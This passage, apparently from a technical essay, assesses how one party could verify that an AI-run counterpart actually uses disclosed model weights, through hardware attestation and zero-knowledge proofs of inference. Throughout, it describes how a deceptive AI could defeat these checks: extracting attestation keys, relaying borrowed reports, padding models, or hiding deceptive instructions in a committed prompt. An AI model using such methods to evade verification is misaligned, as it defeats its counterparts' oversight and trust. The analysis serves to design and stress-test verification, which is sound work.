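*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) closes both gaps in its own setting. Its program hashes the base weights together with their adapter at start-up, and a separate signed statement ties the system prompt and inputs to each output. P would have to do the same for everything else that can change A's behaviour, including memory, sampling code and tools. P should also reject any adapter not included in the hash. A short program with few features suits B much better than a popular serving package with hundreds of options.

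A secret prompt is harder to handle. A may be willing to give B the prompt's hash but not its text, because the text might reveal A's bargaining position. The hash commits A to a specific prompt but doesn't show whether that prompt is harmless. Imamura's proposal may help. A public, measured auditing program runs inside a TEE, reads the private material, and publishes a verdict together with the material's hash. Imamura's prototype ran a standard security scanner on Python code inside an Intel SGX enclave, but the design also allows for other material, such as weights or configuration files. B could ask for A's prompt to be checked for instructions to deceive, and would learn only the result.

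A could run many different audits and show B only the favourable ones, so B should name the auditing program and its settings in advance. The verdict is also only as reliable as the auditor, and a deceptive instruction in ordinary prose is probably much harder to spot than a known kind of bug in Python.

### Which claim the report supports

An accepted report supports the machine claim at the time of measurement. Whether it supports the claim after that depends on P. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses the hash for every later answer, which is sound only if nothing can replace the weights in memory. If P accepts new weights while running, H(W) can be out of date a minute after B reads it. The IETF document notes more generally that a machine's state may change immediately after it produces a report. Requesting a new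 report every hour helps only if P measures the weights again each time.

P can also support the output claim by signing a hash of each input and output, as *KNOX* does. B can then verify that W produced a letter without having to run W or see A's secret context, which re-execution would not allow. But B has to rely on the chips instead of its own arithmetic. None of this supports the sole-control claim.

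### Speed, and use in 2026

Protection slows current GPUs only slightly if the operator sets it up well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models with protection on and off on one server with eight B200 GPUs. With protection on, throughput for a model with 229 billion parameters fell by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. Training throughput on eight GPUs fell by 10 to 13%. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential AI, which sells confidential computing systems, though they note that NVIDIA also reports losses in the low single digits.

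With unmodified serving software, performance losses reached 30 to 40%. The arithmetic runs at full speed, but the processor must encrypt every command it sends to the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds per command. In a test program that sent about 181 commands per step of text generation, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. Bundling all the commands into a single command reduced this to 1.04 times. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long it takes to perform attestation or start the virtual machine.

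Companies already sell attested inference, mainly to customers who want to keep their data from the operator. In September 2026 the Canadian company Cohere announced confidential computing for Model Vault, its service for running models separately for each customer. Kerner reports that Cohere also plans to publish the full serving software so that outside auditors can check that it does not log or leak data (*Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, 2026). B would also need the serving software to be published. Confidential AI and Secret Network offer attested machines on which customers run their own programs.

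### Whom B has to trust

Even a perfect report from A is convincing only if several other parties are honest and competent.

- **The chip makers.** AMD or Intel must certify only keys that sit inside genuine chips, and so must NVIDIA. Anyone who controls a root key can certify a key outside any chip and forge whatever report they like.
- **The firmware authors.** These are largely the same companies, and much of NVIDIA's code is secret. B can confirm that a GPU runs NVIDIA's firmware but can't read it for flaws. Gu and colleagues found that part of the traffic between the driver and the GPU was unencrypted, so a hostile host might reorder, repeat or drop some commands. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.
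- **The certificate services.** B relies on them for news of revoked keys and for the expected firmware hashes. A service that conceals a revocation could lead B to accept a compromised chip.
- **The authors of P and its build tools.** This is the one group B can largely do without, by reading the source and building the program itself.
- **The key broker,** if the weights arrive encrypted.

A cloud customer can usually treat AMD and NVIDIA as neutral suppliers, but B may not be able to if A influences one of them or designs its own chips. The IETF's architecture allows a verifier to bypass the maker by analysing a particular device's security and then storing that device's key. But according to the same document, physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may trust devices on its own premises but not those that others own. This may rule out the approach for B,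 since A owns the machine B wants to check.

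## Does attestation hold when the prover owns the machine?

Chip makers designed attestation for cloud customers. A hospital that rents a server worries that an intruder or a careless employee of the cloud company will read its patients' records. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE separates three roles: the cloud company runs the chip, the chip's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. The cloud company could open the server and attack the chip, but it would gain little from cheating one customer and could lose thousands of others.

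A runs the chip, owns the data and is the party B suspects, and it has no customers to lose. It can take its server apart in private, buy more servers to practise on and work for as long as it likes, perhaps with more engineering skill than any human team. Security designers usually exclude this case. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting properties of generative models, considers an attacker who controls all the software on the host, but not one who taps the memory or swaps the GPU.

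### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that anyone with physical access to a server can carry out by attaching a small device to its memory.

The cheapest of these attacks is Battering RAM. It uses a device that costs under 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the university whose team built it. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack defeats both Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory, an older type that many data centres still use. The attacker can corrupt protected memory or restore its earlier contents.

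WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, obtains the attestation key of an SGX server. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the parts cost less than $1,000, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the attack works within 45 minutes. The researchers told The Hacker News that any hacker could then "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

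*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended this to current products, attacking servers with newer DDR5 memory and recent Intel and AMD processors. The researchers bought their equipment second-hand, again for less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000. On an Intel machine that passed every check as fully up to date, they extracted the key that both SGX and TDX attestation depend on. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine, despite a new AMD feature meant to hide encrypted memory from the host. They write that the results affect nearly all server TEEs on the market.

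Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) names three generations of Xeon processors, including the Xeon 6, and repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation, for the same reason. A fix would also be hard, because the weakness is in the circuit that encrypts memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't update this circuit in existing chips. The older SGX for personal computers had stronger memory encryption but supported only 512 megabytes, far too little for a large language model. The server version uses weaker encryption in order to support a terabyte.

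*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, without opening the server. Each firmware version has its own signing key, which is meant to prevent a key leaked from an old version from being used to forge reports for a newer one. But all these keys are derived from the root secret, so anyone who has it can sign reports for any version.

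AMD fixed the first step of this attack in 2021, according to its *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*. The fix doesn't help B, because A can reinstall the old firmware on its own machine, extract the secret and then sign reports that list the newest firmware. Shen and Qin told AMD about the second step, the extraction, in April 2026. AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action, because the attacker must first exploit the older flaw. B therefore can't rely on the firmware version number in reports from Milan chips, though it could refuse those chips altogether.

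### Why one key is enough

B checks the signature using the report, the signature itself and the public key that the maker has certified. The check passes if the signer had the matching private key, regardless of where the signer kept it. If A has the private key in an ordinary file, it can write a report with the agreed measurement, the right firmware versions, H(W) and B's fresh random number n, then sign it. A can do this while running V on a machine with no protection.

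In Intel's system, Intel certifies a key for each machine, that key certifies an attestation key, and the attestation key signs the reports. Chuang and colleagues took the machine's key, used it to certify their own attestation keys, and signed whatever reports they wanted, on any processor. The random number n doesn't stop this, because A signs after it receives n.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that the maker's certificate ties even a stolen key to the identifier of the chip it came from. If A claims to have 10,000 attested servers, B can therefore demand 10,000 different identifiers. At 45 minutes per chip, one device would need about 312 days to break them all, but A needs to break only one chip to lie about the machine that writes its treaties.

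The server in the previous section had an AMD processor. TEE.fail did not extract AMD's attestation key, which stays inside the security processor, but A doesn't need that key. P, the agreed serving program, keeps its letter-signing key in protected memory, and Chuang and colleagues extracted keys of this kind. A could run P and W honestly, give B a genuine report, then copy P's key out of memory and use it to sign letters written by V.

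GPU attestation offers little further protection. *C8s* (2026), a design for running cloud software in confidential virtual machines, describes the processor as the trust anchor for the GPU's attestation. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the consequence by presenting an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They passed the check while their workload ran unprotected.

### Borrowed reports

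A can also mislead B without breaking any chip, using what security researchers call a relay attack. Suppose A owns two machines. The first runs P and W as agreed, and the second runs V and controls A's drones. B sends n to the second machine and asks for a report. The second machine passes n to the first, gets back a genuine report and hands it to B. Every field in the report is correct, but it describes the first machine.

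*Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) describes an attack on the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in many ordinary computers. Malicious software on someone's computer could forward the owner's questions to a different TPM under the attacker's control, which would correctly report that its own computer was clean. Parno named this the cuckoo attack, after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests. The paper suggests several remedies but finds none fully satisfying.

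As long as P's signing key stays inside the first machine, V can't sign letters with it, so a borrowed report doesn't help V write to B. But B still learns nothing from the report about the machine that controls the drones.

Internet software faces a similar problem when it ties attestation to TLS, the protocol that secures most web connections. One of the two possible attacks is a diversion attack, in which a customer trying to reach one server ends up at another that runs the same attested software. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) describes this attack. Sardar had warned developers in February 2025 that one proposed protocol could not establish which server a customer had reached, even if attestation worked perfectly.

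In a relay attack, the customer accepts a report from a machine other than the one at the far end of the connection. In *Intra-handshake.fail*, accepted for the security conference ESORICS 2026, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet modelled seven ways of tying a report to a connection during its setup. They used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol. The reports contained random numbers from the customer, a value derived early in the connection, the server's public key, or combinations of these. All seven methods allowed relay attacks. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results.

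One of the seven combines a random number with the server's public key, much as P does. Edgeless Systems and Meta used this combination in their own systems. The attack on it works only if someone other than the attested program can get the matching private key, in which case, according to Sardar (2026), the public key gives no protection. A owns the machine, and TEE.fail shows that an owner can extract such a key, so the risk matters here even if a cloud customer might consider it unlikely.

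The proposed remedy is to attest after the connection is set up and include a secret that only its two ends share. In September 2026, the company Privasys switched to attesting after set-up. The remedy should stop an outsider who has stolen a server's signing key, but probably not A, which could read the shared secret from the same memory.

### Revoking stolen keys

If a chip maker learns that a key has leaked, it can add the key to a public list of revoked keys, and B will reject later reports signed with it. This works best against careless thieves, because someone who sells stolen keys or uses one on a public network every day will probably attract attention. A could extract a key in a locked room and use it only once, to sign the report that accompanies a treaty, which would be harder to notice.

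Even a known leak takes time to deal with. Sakurai notes that someone has to report the compromised machine to the maker, which may take a while to update its revocation list. B could act sooner by keeping its own list, but it wouldn't know what to put on it. It could also refuse every chip model that researchers have broken, but after TEE.fail that would leave hardly any servers to accept. Revocation also depends on a trusted third party, because B relies on the maker to investigate and to publish an honest list.

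### Timing the reply

A relayed answer has to travel further than a direct one, and nothing travels faster than light. B can place a clock near A's machine, send a challenge and measure how long the answer takes. This is called distance bounding. If the time the machine needs to compute its answer is uncertain by δ, the answer could have come from as far away as

d = c × δ / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, and the division by two allows for the trip in both directions.

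Attestation is much too slow for distance bounding. Sakurai cites measurements showing that a TPM simulated in software takes about 300 milliseconds to sign a report, and a physical one about 550. If a 300-millisecond operation varies by 1%, δ is 3 milliseconds and d is 450 kilometres, so the honest machine could be in another city. In protocols designed for distance bounding, the device answers with single bits that it prepared in advance, so δ can be a few nanoseconds, and each nanosecond adds only 15 centimetres to d. The SEV-SNP procedure includes no such exchange.

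Timing can still expose a grossly false claim about where a GPU is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) combines timing with evidence about the GPU's network to reject false location claims. Refuting a claim is easier than proving the true location, because one impossible reply time is enough.

Timing has an important advantage for B because it relies only on B's own clock and the laws of physics, not on a third party. But it works only if A lets B put the clock close to the machine and keeps the honest machine far enough away for the clock to detect the delay. A could avoid detection by putting both machines in the same rack. If A has extracted the key, timing doesn't help, since A can load the key into a fast device beside B's clock.

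### Enclosures that erase their keys

Banks keep some of their most valuable keys in sealed modules with sensors that detect drilling, cutting or unusual temperatures. When a sensor goes off, the module erases its keys. A similar enclosure around the processor and its memory would block the 2025 attacks, which all require access to the memory modules.

A server with eight GPUs gives off roughly ten kilowatts of heat, so its enclosure needs large openings for cooling, as well as cables for power and data. A can also buy several identical enclosures, destroy all but one while learning how the sensors work, and then open the last one cleanly. B would have to judge how well the design resists an opponent that may be a better engineer than the people who tested it.

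It also matters who built the enclosure. If A did, it could have left itself a way in. If B did, A has reason to fear a hidden microphone or a switch that erases its keys in the middle of a crisis. Buying from an independent company means trusting that company. The two could instead build the enclosure together, but joint construction raises problems that a later section considers.

### Vouching for the location

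After the attacks of 2025, companies that rely on TEEs began to ask where each machine was. Flashbots, a research organisation that works on the cryptocurrency Ethereum, observes that an attestation report looks the same whether the server is in a large data centre or a garage. A physical attack is much harder if a trustworthy company keeps the server behind locked doors, so someone has to confirm that the server is kept this way.

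Sakurai compares several schemes for this, including Sakurai's own, TEE Anchor. Google also publishes a list of its own machines, and Flashbots now uses that list in its checks.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | How |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD and a registered cloud company | The machine signs reports with a key that AMD issues for that company |
| Google's registry | Google | Anyone can look up whether a processor's identifier belongs to Google |
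| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | The owner signs a certificate that names the machine |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages the machine | A similar certificate, for Intel, AMD and Arm chips |
| Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) | The data centre's operator | The operator certifies a TPM, and the TPM is tied to the TEE's report |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | A group of independent organisations | Members verify where a machine is and enter it in a shared registry |

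If A owns the machine, certificates signed by the owner are useless to B, because A would be promising not to attack its own machine, which is what B doubts. The other schemes help only if someone else has the machine.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025), which introduced DCEA, describes the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party" and argues that a company wouldn't attack its own servers because of the damage to its reputation. That argument is reasonable for a cloud company with ordinary customers. It is weaker when the outcome of a war depends on the report, because A might offer a data centre more than its reputation is worth, or quietly buy the data centre.

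The Proof of Cloud Alliance spreads the trust over several organisations. Members may visit a machine in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags, among other methods. Sakurai describes a majority vote on each addition to the registry, while iExec, a member, says in *Proof of Cloud* that a group of members must all approve. A would have to corrupt several organisations instead of one, which is an improvement if they are independent. If the only members were A and B, however, each would have to do its own inspection of the machine, and the registry would add nothing to it.

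A could also get around all these schemes by extracting a server's key before delivering the server to a respected data centre. The data centre would certify the chip's identifier in good faith, and A could then sign false reports under that identifier from anywhere. Sakurai puts compromised supply chains outside TEE Anchor's scope but suggests that an organisation reset a machine's keys when installing it, for example with the SGX factory reset. For A and B, this means the data centre should buy the server itself or replace its keys before certifying it.

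B could also offer to keep the server on its own premises. That would stop A from attacking the chip, but it would give B the same physical access that made the attacks of 2025 possible. A's private instructions and memory would then be at risk, because the TEE would have to protect them from B.

### If the chip maker is compromised

Anyone who controls a chip maker's root key can certify a key held outside any chip, such as one created on a laptop. The forger could also invent a new chip identifier, so B would find no duplicate.

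The makers may not even need a false certificate. Sakurai writes that the maker of a TEE knows the attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it. NVIDIA states that its recent GPUs never expose their fused signing keys to software, firmware or the host. This protects a key once it is in the chip, but B still can't tell whether anyone kept a copy at the factory. AMD's keys for cloud companies are a clearer case, because AMD's online service manages the secrets used to derive them.

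An AI that had broken into a maker could exploit any of these. It wouldn't have to alter a chip or a factory. One certificate for one key would be enough, and the maker might never notice that it had issued it. Makers presumably guard their root keys closely, often on machines with no network connection. But services that issue certificates for individual chips have to work every day, and A could attack those instead. (A maker could also hide a circuit in the chip itself, a danger that matters most when two parties build a machine together.)

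States have a version of this problem when they depend on foreign chips. According to Sardar and colleagues, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security told The Register that confidential computing alone can't meet the requirements of digital sovereignty. A state can at least build its own chip industry over many years. If B made its own chips, A would have no more reason to trust them than B has to trust A's.

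B could instead require reports from machines by several makers. For example, A would run W on an Intel machine and an AMD machine, and B would accept a letter only if both produced it. If A had a 10% chance of penetrating each company and the chances were independent, it would have a 1% chance of penetrating both. This defends well against a single corrupt employee or a single stolen root key. It does much less against the owner of both machines, since Chuang and colleagues broke Intel's and AMD's protections with the same equipment.

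## What can a cryptographic proof of inference show?

B needs A's private context to re-run W, and needs chips that A cannot open to rely on attestation. A proof of inference requires neither. A runs W and sends the letter with extra data that lets B check that the letter is W's output. The check takes far less work than running W and doesn't depend on whose machines ran it. A can also keep part of the input secret. Like re-execution, though, a proof supports only the output claim.

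### Checking a product without multiplying

Proofs of inference work because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Neural networks spend most of their effort multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, and in the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Freivalds found a fast way to check such a product. Take two small matrices, M and N:

```
M = [1 2]    N = [5 6]    MN = [19 22]
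    [3 4]        [7 8]         [43 50]
```

Suppose A claims that the product is C, which is the same as MN except that the last entry is 51. B picks a test vector r and multiplies C by r. B then multiplies N by r, and M by the result. If C were the true product, the two final results would agree for every r.

With r = (1, 0), multiplying C by r gives (19, 43). Multiplying N by r gives (5, 7), and multiplying M by that result also gives (19, 43), so B misses the error. The error is in C's second column, which r multiplies by 0. With r = (1, 1), C gives (41, 94), but N gives (11, 15), which M turns into (41, 93), so B catches A.

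If A knew r in advance, it could choose errors that the check would miss. B therefore draws r at random from a large set of numbers after A has committed to C. Proof systems use a finite field, which here means the integers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by p. In the example, the two results differ by r's second entry, so B misses the error only if that entry is 0, which happens with probability 1/p.

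The same bound holds for any false product. At least one row of C − MN contains a nonzero number, say in column j. For any choice of r's other entries, exactly one value of the j-th entry makes that row's errors cancel, so B misses the error with a probability of at most 1/p. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, uses a 31-bit prime, for which 1/p is about one in two billion. B can reduce the probability further by repeating the check with a new r.

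Multiplying two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices the ordinary way takes about 550 billion multiplications, while verifying the product with Freivalds' check takes about 200 million. Because B has W, it can reduce the work further by multiplying each weight matrix by a secret r once and reusing the result for each letter, as long as A never learns r.

### From one product to a whole network

To check a whole network this way, B would need every intermediate matrix, which is a lot of data, and would have to compute every step between the multiplications itself. The sum-check protocol, published by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan in the early 1990s, avoids this by letting B check a sum of very many terms without seeing them.

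The protocol extends a matrix beyond its own rows and columns. If the two rows of a matrix are numbered 0 and 1, a straight line through them gives a "row" for every number x in the field: (1 − x) times row 0 plus x times row 1. Columns work the same way. B might randomly pick row 2 and column 3. In the true product, row 2 is (67, 78), so the value at column 3 is −2 × 67 + 3 × 78 = 100. In A's false product, the value at the same point is 106. One wrong entry changes the value at nearly every point outside the original matrix, so B can check a single random point.

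The value there should equal row 2 of M times column 3 of N, by the rule for multiplying matrices. Row 2 is (5, 6) and column 3 is (8, 10), and 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 is indeed 100. In a real network, this sum has thousands of terms, and A proves it as follows.

1. A extends (5, 6) and (8, 10) along straight lines, which gives 5 + k and 8 + 2k. Their product is g(k) = 40 + 18k + 2k². At k = 0 and k = 1, g equals the two terms of the sum, 40 and 60.
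2. A sends g, and B checks that g(0) + g(1) is the claimed total.
3. B picks a random number, say 4, and computes g(4) = 144.
4. B checks that the two lines really give this value at 4. They do, because 9 × 16 = 144.

To defend the false total of 106, A would have to send a different polynomial, such as 43 + 18k + 2k². At k = 4 this gives 147, so B rejects it. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so B accepts a false one with probability at most 2/p.

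For matrices of size 8,192, the index k has 13 binary digits. A and B go through one round per digit, and each round halves the number of terms, so B handles 13 short polynomials instead of the 8,192 terms. In general, B accepts a false sum with probability at most nd/F, where n is the number of rounds, d the degree of the polynomials and F the size of the field. Solberg draws B's random numbers from an enlarged field with about 2^124 elements, which puts the bound for 13 rounds of quadratics below 2^-119.

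Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum chained such checks together in a protocol called GKR. After each sum-check, B needs one value from the extended weight matrix and one from the extended input matrix. The input matrix is the previous layer's output, so its value becomes the claim for the next sum-check. A and B work backwards from the letter to the prompt. If B knows the prompt and W, it can check the final claims itself.

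Some steps in a network, such as rounding and exponentials, are awkward to write as sums of products. Recent systems use tables for these steps, and A has to show that every input-output pair it used appears in the agreed table. A method called LogUp checks this by picking a random Z, adding up 1/(Z − a) for every value a that A looked up, and comparing the total with what the table's entries would give.

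Small oversights here can invalidate a proof. In a field with p elements, p copies of a fraction add to zero, so A could look up a false value p times and the error would vanish. A run of 16,384 tokens in Sable needs about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times p. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups smaller than p and keeps a separate count for each group, though one proof covers all the groups.

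### Tying the proof to W

The GKR protocol ends with claims about the values of W's matrices at random points. B can compute these values from its own copy of W, which takes about as many multiplications as running W on one token. A commitment to the weights can spare B most of this work.

The usual method treats a list of weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and computes the polynomial's values at twice as many points as there are weights (a Reed–Solomon code). Changing one weight changes at least half of the values, so B can detect a substitution by checking a few random positions. A hashes all the values into a tree and publishes the top of the tree. When A later makes a claim about W, B asks for values at random positions, checks them against the tree and tests whether they fit the claim. Solberg's proofs open each column of weights at 153 random positions.

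B can compute the top of the tree from W, so A can't commit to a different file. The opened positions gradually leak the weights, and an observer could reconstruct all of them after about 19,000 proofs. A company with a secret model could not accept this, but A has already disclosed W.

### Hiding the context

A's context may contain information it doesn't want B to see, such as the smallest share of the disputed region A would accept. If A had no such secrets, B could re-run W itself, and a proof would only save B some computing. A proof is zero-knowledge if B learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. AI companies want zero-knowledge proofs mainly to protect their weights. W is public, but A still needs one to protect its context.

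A first publishes a hiding commitment to its secret context. It then proves that some text fits this commitment and that W produces the letter when given that text, the correspondence and the agreed seed.

The sum-checks could also reveal the text, because the polynomials that A sends depend on it. Before a sum-check on g, A therefore commits to a random polynomial h and states the sum of h. B then picks a random number ρ, and they run the sum-check on g + ρh, so that h hides g. Adding h doesn't help A lie, because if A's stated sum for g is false, the resulting sum for g + ρh is also false for all but at most one value of ρ.

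The hidden text could still contain an instruction from V, such as an order to word the withdrawal clause so that it lapses. The proof would be valid, because W did generate the letter from text that included that instruction. FlashProve-Next, the system Song describes, limits A's freedom somewhat. It commits to the hidden prompts in advance as part of the model's identity and links the hidden history in each turn of a conversation to the previous turn, so A couldn't add a new secret prompt halfway through the talks.

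A and B could also prove a second run on the same committed text, in which a network chosen by B checks whether the text contains an instruction to deceive. B would learn only the result. This would serve the same purpose as Imamura's audit inside a TEE, without relying on a chip maker. It would probably take about as much computation as the first proof, and the second network might still miss a cleverly worded instruction.

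Failed proofs can also leak information. Song points out that in some systems an honest prover can't always produce a proof, and that success depends on hidden numbers inside the network. Each time A has to tell B that a proof failed, B learns a little about A's context.

### Which version of W the proof is about

Finite fields have no fractions and no rounding, so most proof systems replace the network with an integer version. Solberg turns the weights into whole numbers from −127 to 127, gives each group of weights its own power-of-two scale, and sets an exact rounding rule for every step.

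The design must also keep all quantities below p. A sum of 32,768 products of such weights with inputs of the same size can reach about 2^29, below a p of about 2^31. If a sum could exceed p, it would wrap around to a smaller number, and A could prove an equation that holds for the remainders but is false for the numbers themselves.

The integer version behaves somewhat differently from the original network. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the two versions had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The effect on ability seems smaller. Integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and within 1.7 points on school mathematics problems.

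Cloud companies run the floating-point version of a model, and Song argues that this makes integer proofs a poor fit for them. On long texts, the outputs of the integer and floating-point versions diverge, so an honest company can't produce a proof for the reply it gave.

A and B can avoid this by agreeing that the integer version is W. A would disclose and run it, and B would study it. Exact integer arithmetic gives the same result on every chip, so it also removes the rounding noise that made one altered word in a treaty hard to detect. B would have to repeat any safety tests it ran on the floating-point original, since the two networks may rank different words first at one position in seven.

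### What proofs cost

| System | Date | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per run |
| zkGPT | 2025 | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds per run on a CPU |
| FlashProve | November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 110 tokens per second |
| Sable | November 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
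| FlashProve-Next | November 2026 | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds for a sample of one response |

The two oldest systems are mainly of historical interest. zkLLM was notable for its small proofs, around 200 kilobytes according to *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026). *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) aimed to make proofs for language models more efficient, but it was tested on GPT-2, which was already small and old by then. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) still described zero-knowledge proofs as infeasible for large models.

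In August of the same year, the start-up Attestable contradicted that judgement when it announced $20 million in funding and said it had made such proofs practical. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the company gave early results from a single NVIDIA H100 and listed two limits it called temporary: a window of 16,000 tokens and integer matrix products.

FlashProve followed on November 2. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes it as joint work with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, a company that builds cryptographic proof systems. The test model, Llama 4 Maverick, uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. The only earlier proof of inference for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, or about 51 seconds per token, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI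 model really answered you* (2026).

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports the other time and storage requirements. The prover commits to the weights once, which takes about 39 minutes, and can then serve roughly 16 million requests. Each proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and B could check it in about 21 seconds on a single processor thread. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The speed in the table comes from proving 24 requests together, so a whole batch takes nearly four minutes.

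By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the single most likely next token after the text in the window, as Solberg notes in a comparison of the two systems. An optional mode checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a letter that A cut off before its last clause would still pass.

Sable's proof covers every token, the sampling from an agreed seed, and the rule for when to stop, which is much closer to what B needs. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the same text with Solberg's own software, and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens at public GPU prices. The proof is large, at about 135 megabytes, but one processor core can check it in 19 seconds. B could run such a check on a slow chip that it trusts, which matters when B wants to inspect a machine it did not build. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge,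 and B has to see the whole prompt.

This overhead is trivial for a treaty but a problem if B wants proofs of everything A does. If letters took up 1% of A's computing, and proving them took 50 times as much computing as producing them, the proofs would add 50% to A's total. Proving all of A's outputs would multiply the total by about 50.

Proof software can also contain mistakes. FlashProve includes proofs of the protocol's main properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, but doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. B doesn't have to trust the program that makes the proofs, since a faulty one can't turn a false claim into a valid proof. B relies instead on its own verifier, which it can write itself. A does have to trust the proving program, because a bug in it could expose A's secret context.

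### Proving only a sample

FlashProve-Next reduces the work by proving only random parts of a computation. A runs W in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, records the numbers that pass between its operations, and commits to the whole record. A hash of the commitment determines which parts to check, and A proves in zero knowledge that each chosen part is correct to within the rounding error that its hardware could cause. Each check starts from recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't build up and A doesn't need an integer version.

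Song divides the work into three pools: the computation on the input, the computation behind the generated text, and the choice of each token. The standard setting takes 105 samples from each pool. If half of a pool is wrong, each sample has a 1/2 chance of missing the errors, and the chance that all 105 miss them is 2^-105.

The target is a failure rate of at most 2^-40. The number of samples is as high as 105 because A can retry. If the hash selects a part that A faked, A can change a random value in its commitment and get a new selection, repeating this in private until the samples miss the faked parts. Song allows for 2^64 attempts over the lifetime of the service. The probability that at least one succeeds is at most 2^64 × 2^-105 = 2^-41, which leaves room for other errors.

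With 105 samples per pool, the system does not guarantee detection if a provider gets just under half of the computation wrong, or replaces just under half of the tokens, in every response. To lower this tolerance to just under a tenth, Song needs 691 samples per pool, which takes about 6.6 times as much proving work.

This trade-off suits cloud customers, who mainly worry that the provider will save money by running a cheaper model. It suits B badly, because changing "shall" to "may" in a 1,000-token treaty alters only 0.1% of the tokens, and Song explicitly leaves such small tampering out of scope. With the same allowance for retries, a threshold of 0.1% would require about 73,000 samples, but the treaty has only 1,000 tokens, so A might as well prove every token.

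B could cut the number of samples by choosing them itself after A has committed, and by counting A's attempts. FlashProve-Next has a mode that uses an outside seed and needs 153 samples in total for a failure rate of 2^-20. The table's figure of 450 seconds is for this mode. Song has yet to complete the argument that this faster version is zero-knowledge.

None of the three systems from November 2026 both proves every token of a letter exactly and hides part of what W read. Techniques exist for each task, so combining them looks like an engineering problem, but A and B would have to solve it.

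### What the proof leaves out

The Hollow-LLM paper, from July 2026, describes a provider that advertises a large model and keeps its weights secret. The provider pads a small model to the advertised size. Some of the added layers pass their input along unchanged, and others have thousands of extra columns that do nothing. The provider then commits to the padded weights and answers every customer with the small model alone. Its proofs are valid because the padded model would give exactly the same answers. As Gong and colleagues put it, a proof of correct inference does not show how much effort went into the output.

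The paper excludes public weights from its analysis, and disclosure changes what a proof shows. When the weights are hidden, a proof shows only that the output came from some weights that fit the commitment. Once A discloses W, the proof is about a particular file, and B could find the idle layers by inspecting it. B also has little reason to care how much computation A does, because a shortcut that always gives W's outputs is as good as W. The paper shows why A can't replace disclosure with a hash and a stream of proofs, since B would learn nothing about how the committed network behaves.

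A proof, like a match in re-execution, shows that A has a valid computation but not which machine did it. If B contributed to the seed, B also knows that A made the proof after receiving B's number. But A could have rented a GPU for two minutes to write and prove the letter with W, while V runs on all of A's other machines and controls the drones.

### What a capable prover might break

Freivalds' check and interactive GKR are sound against any prover, however much computing power it has. A cheating prover succeeds only if B happens to draw the few random numbers that let the lie through. Both would remain sound even if P = NP, which would break most of modern cryptography. The prover must not be able to predict B's numbers, and B must be able to check the last claims itself, which disclosure makes possible for the claims about W.

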